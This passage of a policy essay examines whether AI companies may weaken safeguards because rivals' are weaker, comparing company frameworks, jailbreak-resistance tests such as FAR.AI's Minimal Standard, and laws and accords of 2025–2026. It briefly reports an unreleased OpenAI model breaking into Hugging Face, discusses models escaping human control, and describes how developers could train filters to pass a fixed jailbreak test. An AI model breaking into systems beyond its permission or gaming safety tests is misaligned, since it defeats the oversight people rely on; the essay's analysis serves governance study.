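The threat of another order may still have influenced other American developers. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Moussouris says every American developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out. She means this as a criticism, but that pressure is also the most plausible way for an order against one company to reduce total harm, because attackers blocked from one model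 would have fewer good substitutes. The pressure doesn't apply to Z.ai, which put the weights of the much stronger GLM-5.3 online two months later.

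## May a company weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weaker?

Several leading AI companies reserve the right to lower their safeguards, or to leave out stronger ones, if a rival is less careful. They reason that if attackers can switch to another model and get the same help, a safeguard annoys honest users without protecting anyone. That can be correct for one safeguard at one company. But it works badly as a general rule, because companies rarely know enough about their rivals to apply it, and each company that weakens its safeguards gives the next one a reason to do the same.

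### Risk compared with what?

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk easier to measure because researchers can test whether people do better with a model than without it, while catastrophes are too rare for them to estimate absolute risk reliably.

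Alaga and Chen's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025) discusses the difficulty of choosing a baseline for measuring the risk a new model adds. A company could compare its new model with a world without AI, the models available in 2023, its own previous model, or its rivals' current models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 attacks a year would succeed once a company releases a new model with light safeguards.

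| Baseline | Successful attacks in that world | Attacks the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 25 |
| The models of 2023 | 6 | 24 |
| The company's previous model | 15 | 15 |
| A rival's new model, already on sale | 29 | 1 |

All four results are correct, but they have different uses. A company can use the first two to decide whether its model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. The last one shows how little the company can achieve alone while the rival's model is unchanged.

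Unlike a fixed baseline such as 2023, a baseline made of rivals' models rises whenever one of those models becomes more dangerous. A level of risk that would have caused alarm in 2023 can therefore look normal a few years later.

Other industries also use marginal risk, but seldom in this way. European transport regulators expect a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, which holds companies to good practice. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The closest precedent they find is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus adds fairly little risk if many already do. But those laboratories work under strict government oversight, and AI companies mostly don't.

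### What the companies allow themselves

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six took rivals' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks do so only in a phrase or two. Microsoft considers how much help a model gives beyond existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon uses similar wording that may or may not cover other companies' models.

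OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause. It applies when another developer releases a model with a dangerous level of ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed the facts about the other model.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
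- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

These conditions are stricter than anything in the other companies' policies from that time, but they leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a rise in ordinary ransomware attacks might not count. The fourth condition doesn't specify how much more protective than its rivals OpenAI must be. If a rival's model takes an hour to jailbreak and OpenAI's takes a hundred, OpenAI could go down to two hours and still satisfy it. The second condition ought to prevent such a large cut, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

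Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Before a release, an internal advisory group considers whether the safeguards are sufficient, taking into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's promise to announce an adjustment doesn't clearly cover that routine judgement, although it also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release can change how OpenAI responds to a model that reaches this level, but it can't move the model back below it.

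The clause may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, but it has been adding requirements in the meantime. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes new safety cases and stricter tests that slow its releases.

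In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but kept the argument that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also said that it might protect a model's weights less strictly if public models with similar abilities had weaker security. Both points have some merit, since a thief gains little by stealing a model if he can download an equally capable one. A company could cite them when campaigning for common rules, but it could also use them as an excuse to wait for those rules.

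Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set the most permissive test. A model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could argue that the catastrophe would still be possible without its own. The test, taken literally, would then classify neither model as critical, even though removing both would prevent the catastrophe.

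Meta has since largely abandoned that test. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2), Meta mainly considers whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. A model can do that even if rival models could too, so a competitor's weak safeguards no longer excuse Meta from adding its own. The older wording remains only in part of the definition of the highest risk level. The framework also covers only outcomes that nobody could bring about without general-purpose AI, so it uses the no-AI baseline from the table.

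### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because this would add only a small amount of risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

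This escape clause was in a footnote, while the summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took that as a binding promise to pause if necessary, and Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic failed to correct them.

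In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Its reason, given in the version in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it only recommends to the whole industry.

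Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These include filters at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model weights. If a model could help a well-funded team design new weapons of this kind, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of requests.

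Under the stricter recommendations for the industry, a developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't reliably jailbreak the model or misuse a stolen copy. This would probably require security good enough to stop hackers working for a state. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. So the policy doesn't let Anthropic weaken its current biology filters because a rival is careless, but that carelessness can still keep Anthropic from promising better ones.

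Hacking has no entry of its own in either list. The older policy mentioned it as an ability under assessment, but Williams and Freund note that the rewrite removed the reference. Anthropic does filter hacking requests to Fable 5, but the new policy doesn't commit it to any minimum. It is therefore free to let Fable 5 find whatever flaws rival models can already find, as it said in July it would like to do.

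Anthropic makes three further commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead over all competitors | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release until it can |
| All competitors at the same level have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can |
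| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two commitments cover only models that reach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The second also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so it does not apply if even one of them is careless, or is careful but secretive. The third is the most useful against jailbreaks. If OpenAI developed a cheap filter that stopped many more attacks than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to try to match it.

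Anthropic's policy also requires it to disclose when it relies on comparisons with rivals. This applies if it judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and goes ahead partly because its own systems would add little to that risk. It must then explain in its regular risk report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. If the comparison played a major role, the report needs approval from both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. However, Anthropic itself judges whether the comparison played a major role. It can also rewrite the policy with the board's approval, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

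### Was the change an improvement?

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation, while a report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway won't cause the same reaction. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy's escape clause would have let it continue in any case. The clause would also have rewarded the company for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. On balance they prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that makes a written promise it won't follow.

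They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they stress that Anthropic has not lowered any protection it already had. Their main remaining complaint is that the company still largely evaluates itself. They would have liked more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals.

A change in Anthropic's policy may matter more than it seems. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals fell short. Now it starts from a lower level and promises to raise it only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Often nobody knows how good a rival's safeguards are, and in that case protections stayed high under the old policy but stay at the lower level under the new one.

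Other critics have been harsher. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic included its abandoned commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show that risks are under control. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei replied with his own list, which included very aggressive biology filters and the delayed release of Mythos. Thezvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. The choices are reasonable evidence that Anthropic will keep some expensive safeguards when its rivals don't, but they can't show what it would do if it were falling behind, the situation the old commitment was for.

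### How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its rivals

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years, after comparing them with rivals' models. Anyone can modify a downloaded model, so testing only the version with its refusals intact would have revealed little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as possible, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained one copy, with access to a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another on hacking puzzles.

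They then compared these altered copies with two baselines. The copies performed worse than the first, o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High danger level in both subjects. The second baseline was the best open-weight models of the time, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, the altered gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of these models, which came close to its score on most tests without any special training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release wouldn't substantially advance what people could do with open-weight models, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

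This was a better use of the marginal risk argument than most. OpenAI's researchers measured rivals' models instead of relying on the rivals' claims, and they tested their own model at its most dangerous. The decision also rested on the model staying below a fixed danger level, so OpenAI didn't need the clause that lets it lower its safeguards.

But the biology result was still a small increase. Once people had downloaded gpt-oss, it became part of the baseline for the next open-weight model. That model's developer could then find another small increase and reach the same conclusion. OpenAI also could not have taken gpt-oss back if researchers had later found a better way to bring out its abilities.

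### Can a company know that its rival is less careful?

The argument for relaxing safeguards has four premises: a rival's model is as capable as the company's own, the rival's safeguards are weaker, lowering the company's safeguards to match would therefore add no meaningful harm, and keeping them has real drawbacks.

The first premise is hard to establish, because companies struggle to measure even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not determine whether the model needed them. A rival's published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. Comparison is still difficult at the end of 2026. OpenAI has proposed basing shared standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the values are hard to compare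 between companies, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The second premise has become easier to check since October 2025, when Williams and colleagues worried that a company would underestimate its rivals' safeguards, because companies keep some of them secret and others don't show in a model's behaviour. Outsiders can now at least measure how hard a hosted model is to jailbreak. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 and found a gap between Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 that was too large to put down to a misunderstanding. But such a test leaves out bans and monitoring, and its result can quickly go out of date.

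A company could choose whichever evidence suits it. In August 2026, a developer could have cited GLM-5.3's success at building exploits to justify relaxing its hacking filters, or the model's weaker results in long attacks to justify keeping them. Williams and colleagues expect commercial pressure to push companies towards the evidence for relaxing safeguards. They also suspect that companies tend to overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of others.

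Every decision about safeguards rests on uncertain evidence, so supporters of relaxing them can fairly object to a demand for certainty in this case alone. But it still makes sense to demand stronger evidence for relaxing as the possible harm grows, because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. A company that wrongly keeps a safeguard inconveniences some customers until it finds out, while a company that wrongly drops one may help someone carry out an attack, and can't correct the mistake if it has also published the model's weights.

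The third premise holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from combining the two. It also assumes that the harm comes from people who use one model in place of another. That assumption makes little sense for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's clause covers along with weapons and hacking. If each of two models has a separate 1% chance of escaping human control, running both is almost twice as dangerous as running one, so a rival's weak safeguards don't make it safer for a company to weaken its own.

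### What does keeping a safeguard cost?

The fourth premise is true, but some safeguards burden a company much more than others. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models during training uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published that November, describes the pause as a real competitive disadvantage that the company accepted without knowing whether others met comparable standards. A company that takes on such burdens alone may fall behind, which is what Anthropic fears.

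Both of those measures mainly protect against models that misbehave on their own. A filter against jailbreaks burdens a company much less. It turns away some honest customers and adds to the cost of each answer, but it doesn't stop the company from training its next model. Anthropic's argument that less careful developers would take the lead is therefore a better reason for not pausing alone than for removing a biology filter. Anthropic seems to agree, since it dropped the commitment to pause and kept the filters.

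The case for relaxing a filter is strongest when the filter blocks a lot of useful work and prevents little harm. Fable 5's hacking filter comes close to this when it blocks searches for flaws that other models also find, which anyone can confirm by running those models on the same code. The case for relaxing a biology filter is much weaker, because such a filter hinders fewer innocent users, outsiders can't easily check how much a rival's model would help an attacker, and a mistake could kill a great many people.

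Williams and colleagues mention that a strong safeguard can also earn a company customers' trust, make future regulators easier to deal with, and limit the damage to its reputation if something goes wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that it can help with recruitment. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this.

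He calls this a race to the top, though he accepts that companies also face real commercial pressure to cut corners. His evidence is his own recollection, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, suggests a less flattering explanation. People who want to work at Anthropic may praise its safety practices because they expect they will have to fit in there. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about those practices, but might still copy them.

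### What if every company reasons this way?

AI companies watch each other, so one company's safeguards can affect its rivals', which the argument so far has treated as fixed. When every company measures itself against its competitors, the least careful one effectively sets the standard for all of them. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, which one company can start by abandoning its safeguards.

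In the earlier invented example with two equally good models, five attacks a year succeed while both companies have perfect safeguards. If company B drops its safeguards, the total rises to 30. Company A then correctly judges that dropping its own safeguards would add no harm, so it drops them too.

Weakening A's safeguards does damage when B later strengthens its own, perhaps because a regulator forces it to. The total falls back to five if A has kept its safeguards, but if A has dropped them, B's attackers move to A and the total doesn't fall. B can foresee this, which makes it less likely to strengthen its safeguards.

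A safeguard that prevents nothing today can therefore still be worth keeping in case the rival improves. Suppose there is a 40% chance that B will restore its safeguards at the start of next year. Keeping A's safeguards would then prevent, on average, ten of next year's 25 extra attacks. Such a change by B is plausible, since X restricted Grok's image editing within weeks after governments and regulators objected. A could plan to restore its own safeguards as soon as B does, but it would have to notice quickly and have kept its filters working. If each company waits for the other to go first, neither will restore its safeguards.

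Williams and colleagues present the race to the bottom as a danger but give no example of a company formally lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. There is also some evidence against such a race. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on them. OpenAI began its pause without any guarantee that rivals would follow, and Anthropic has separately delayed training new models by six weeks. But companies can also copy weaker commitments, and Williams and Freund fear that others will treat Anthropic's new policy as permission to weaken their own, without adopting its risk reports.

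### Small increases add up

Safeguards could also erode without any dramatic defection. Suppose a company makes a change that increases the total risk by 5% and decides that this isn't meaningful. Another company does the same, measured against the new total. After *n* such steps the risk has grown by a factor of

1.05^*n*

If each weakening of a company's safeguards raises the risk by 5%, ten such steps raise it by 63%, and 15 more than double it. If six companies each took two steps a year, the risk would rise by about 80% annually, yet each company could truthfully report that none of its steps had added more than 5%.

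Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep" for the same reason. Nobody has measured how large the steps are, and the 5% figure is only an illustration. But policies that allow any increase short of a "meaningful" or "small" one, without putting a number on it, can't rule out steps of that size.

Most steps to relax safeguards will add some harm, because a rival's model is hardly ever a perfect substitute. If attackers really could get identical help elsewhere, relaxing would add nothing, even if it happened repeatedly. Total harm also has a ceiling. In the example with two equal models, removing every safeguard can't push the total above 30 successful attacks. But that ceiling rises with each more capable generation of models.

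If every company also reported how much its model adds over a fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, the tenth 5% step would appear as part of a 63% increase. Several companies already use such a baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. They could also use it to decide whether to relax a safeguard, and limit the total increase instead of each step. But one company can't enforce that limit on the others, and it may not know how many steps they have already taken.

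### Would a court accept the excuse?

Arguing that an attacker would have got the same help elsewhere may be a poor defence in court. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognises a risk, installs a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor can hardly claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable, since its own documents would show that it knew of the risk.

They compare the situation to a man who works in five asbestos mines during his life, when exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the man would have fallen ill even if that owner had protected him. If courts asked only whether the harm would have happened anyway, all five owners would escape liability. Courts in some jurisdictions have therefore dropped that test in such cases and hold each owner responsible.

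The comparison fits best when several models contribute to the same person's injury, for example when different image generators produce fake nudes of one woman. It fits less well when an attacker uses a single model and could have used another. In that case only one company helped him, and a court would have to divide the blame between the company and the attacker. Williams and colleagues regard the legal risk as real in principle, but they don't attempt a full legal analysis.

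Amodei wants AI companies to be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with safety regulations, with responsibility divided according to fault. Under such a rule, a rival's carelessness wouldn't excuse a company, because the company would be judged on its own care. But courts often consider industry practice when deciding what care is reasonable. If every company had lowered its safeguards to match the weakest, courts might require less of all of them.

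## Can shared standards raise the weakest safeguards?

If courts judge a company's care partly by what the rest of its industry does, the standard can fall when safeguards weaken across the industry. A common rule could prevent that, but at the end of 2026 the main laws and agreements don't specify how hard a model must be to jailbreak. Most of them require companies to publish plans and report incidents. The most concrete test of jailbreak resistance comes from a non-profit that can't enforce it.

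### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose two companies sell equally capable models (the numbers are invented again). Good safeguards cost each company 4, in filters, staff and annoyed customers. They also bring each company 6, by preventing a disaster that would hurt the whole industry, but only if both companies have them. If just one does, attackers switch to the other model and the disaster happens anyway. Company A's result then depends on what B does:

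| | B has safeguards | B has none |
|---|---|---|
| A has safeguards | 2 | −4 |
| A has none | 0 | 0 |

Company A does better with safeguards if company B has them, and better without them if B doesn't. The same is true for B. So the situation is stable if both have safeguards or if neither does, because no company gains by changing alone. Two companies without safeguards need only enough confidence in each other to adopt them together, and a public promise with a common deadline might give them that confidence.

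Now suppose that customers dislike refusals, so a company without safeguards takes business worth 3 from one that has them.

| | B has safeguards | B has none |
|---|---|---|
| A has safeguards | 2 | −7 |
| A has none | 3 | 0 |

A now does better without safeguards whatever B does: it gets 3 instead of 2 if B has safeguards, and 0 instead of −7 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both go without safeguards and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both had them. A promise to keep safeguards no longer helps, because each company gains by breaking it.

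A fine for skipping safeguards can change this. If B complies, A gains only 1 by skipping, so any fine above 1 makes A comply too. If B skips, complying leaves A 7 worse off than skipping, so only a fine above 7 would make A comply. With a fine of 4, both companies complying and both skipping are again stable outcomes. That fine works if the companies already comply or trust each other to start on the same day, but it fails if each expects the other to keep skipping safeguards and pay the fine.

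These figures assume that the regulator catches every violation. If it catches one in four, the fines have to be four times as large, above 4 and above 28. Losing a government contract would work like a fine and may be easier to arrange.

Real companies sometimes behave differently from those in the second table. Anthropic and OpenAI had strong safeguards in July 2026 while two rivals had weak ones, so both evidently gained something from strong safeguards even when rivals lacked them, such as customers' trust or a lower risk of lawsuits. Each unit of this private benefit lowers the fine needed to make a company adopt strong safeguards by one unit. A rule therefore has to reach the companies that get little private benefit.

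### Comparing the instruments

The table covers the main instruments, including one bill that Congress hasn't passed.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Resistance to jailbreaks | Who checks | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Leading models that FAR.AI tests | Common jailbreaks must not work reliably | FAR.AI | Bad publicity |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it, for their most capable models | Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" | The developer, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | Fines under the EU's AI Act |
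| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | No set level | The developer and state officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | No set level | The developer and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | No set level | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | No penalty |
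| Paris Call | Nine or ten companies | Signers acknowledge the risk | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" | No penalty |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | No set level | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A judge can halt a model in an emergency |

### A pass mark for jailbreaks

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard in July 2026 alongside its test results. The standard lists common types of jailbreak. Under it, "no known or readily discoverable instance" of these should reliably get a model to help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

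Timm and colleagues ask only whether a developer has done what several of its competitors already do with publicly described methods. They don't try to work out how secure a model ought to be, which would take a full safety case. A company that fails can't claim that the task was impossible. The Minimal Standard also compares a company with its careful rivals, whereas under companies' own policies a careless rival can become a reason to relax. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as defences improve.

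Version 1.0 is deliberately easy to pass. It covers only harms in the subjects listed above, and it won't include jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies until a later version. Passing is therefore weak evidence of strong safeguards, but failing means that attackers can get through with methods other companies already stop.

FAR.AI can't punish anyone, but governments could use its test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests making the test a condition for selling to the public sector, or using it to decide which models most need further testing. The sales condition could motivate a company that wants government customers more than a modest fine would.

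Because the test is fixed, a developer could train its filter to recognise the building blocks in FAR.AI's collection and leave it weak against everything else. The standard is partly meant to get developers to recognise those blocks. They come mostly from places where novices find jailbreaks, so a filter that recognised them in any combination would stop a lot of people. Memorising particular prompts wouldn't be enough, because there are far too many combinations. FAR.AI also rewrote the published jailbreaks instead of copying them, since developers tend to block the exact wording of popular ones, and it held some attacks back.

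Training a model to pass the test is still a problem if buyers or regulators overestimate what a pass means. One remedy is to add a second set of attacks that no developer has seen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model stops 99% of the known attacks and 70% of the unseen ones, while another stops 98% and 95%. The first model has the higher official score but gives worse protection. However, whoever hosts a model can read every request, so the second set is no longer secret once testers have used it. Testers would need a steady supply of new attacks, which takes skilled people and money.

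A company could also meet a shared standard by making its model refuse almost every question about biology. Any standard that governments enforce should therefore count how many innocent requests a model refuses. Otherwise, it will push companies towards the oversensitive filters that defenders complained about after the Fable 5 affair.

### Europe's requirement without a number

The European Union's AI Act is the only binding law in the table that comes close to requiring protection against jailbreaks. It puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in that group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Grok's developer, then called xAI, signed only the chapter on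 safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but must still show in some other way that it complies with the law.

The safety chapter requires a developer's safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code lists jailbreaking as an example. The developer must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and must normally let independent outsiders test the model.

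Grok's developer and Google have both accepted this requirement, but their models were the two that FAR.AI jailbroke for less than $300. Either "sufficiently" allows fairly weak safeguards or the two companies are not meeting the requirement. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, a few weeks after FAR.AI's tests, so it is too early to know how strictly it will interpret the word.

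A vague standard has an advantage, because a company can't train its model to pass a test that nobody has written down. But it is also hard to prove that a company has breached such a standard. A regulator could combine a vague standard with a public test, treating a failed test as strong evidence of a breach without treating a pass as proof of compliance.

The Code also lets a developer compare its model with another one, but under very different conditions from those in the companies' own policies. A developer can skip some of the work, including the outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than what the Code calls a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed the full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about how the reference model works and what safeguards it has, and must have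 no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous ability, and have no known difference that would make it riskier.

A developer usually knows that much only about its own models, although it could perhaps learn enough about a rival's open-weight model. The comparison also wouldn't help a company that wants to relax its safeguards because a competitor's model is unsafe, since the company would have to argue that the same model was safe.

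The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Do disclosure laws change anything?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves, so a company could publish a plan for filters that stop only careless users, build those filters, and comply fully.

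Disclosure does, however, turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Once a company has published its plan, California can sue it for breaking the plan or for misleading the public about catastrophic risks. Published plans also make it harder for a company to misjudge, or pretend to misjudge, its rivals' safeguards. But enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less, and SB 53 does little to prevent this. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to convince the state that the change is justified.

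SB 53 addresses switching directly. The law doesn't count the risk from information that a model gives out if the public can already get substantially the same information from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A company can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model adds nothing. This is the no-AI baseline from the last section.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was a performance requirement, though a vague one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to drop the ban and bring the act close to California's law. New York's law will still be stricter in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while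 California normally gives them 15 days, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them.

Neither law would require the developer of an easily jailbroken model to fix it, unless the developer had committed to doing so in its own plan. The laws may help against jailbreaks mainly by giving facts to courts, customers and future lawmakers.

### Promises in Washington and Paris

Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. They include all four developers in FAR.AI's test, including the two with the weakest safeguards. Microsoft and Amazon, which host other companies' models, are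 not on the list.

Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all. The controls should cover risks such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. But according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a weak filter could pass if it works as designed. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the Accord has no common auditor or single testing method, so six auditors could apply six different standards.

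The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the auditor, and announced a timetable for its technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
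| January 31, 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance, if it can |

The last item is less firm than the rest. The White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says only that the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting. There is also no deadline for the auditors' work, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31, hear nothing from it for a year, and still meet every deadline.

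A common timetable like this might be enough in the first version of the game, because each company can see the others moving, but it isn't enough in the second, because a company that quietly does the minimum keeps its customers and faces no penalty. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

The six companies could make the Accord much more useful without a new law. They have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they need minimum standards of their own by the end of January anyway. If they all told their auditors to run the same jailbreak tests and publish the results, the Accord would have something like a pass mark.

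France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, has a different list of signers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer, are on neither list. The signers therefore include the two companies that held out against FAR.AI's jailbreaks but not the two that failed to.

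It would not bind those two to much anyway. The developers "acknowledge the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards", but don't commit to making their models harder to jailbreak. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This is weaker than the mandatory testing of the most advanced models that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for seven weeks earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

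Two other commitments in the Paris Call may be more useful. The signers agreed to publish the harmless parts of their evaluations in a standard format, with a shared public collection that could include test methods. This would make safeguards easier to compare. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This second commitment adds little today, but it would matter if one of those authorities adopted a jailbreak test.

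Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, doesn't object to the declaration's text, but he says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it will never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". That is slightly too strong. Anthropic and OpenAI built their filters before any American law required a plan for them, and lawmakers later drew on the companies' voluntary frameworks. But voluntary commitments have worked best with companies that were already the most willing to act.

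### What Congress might add

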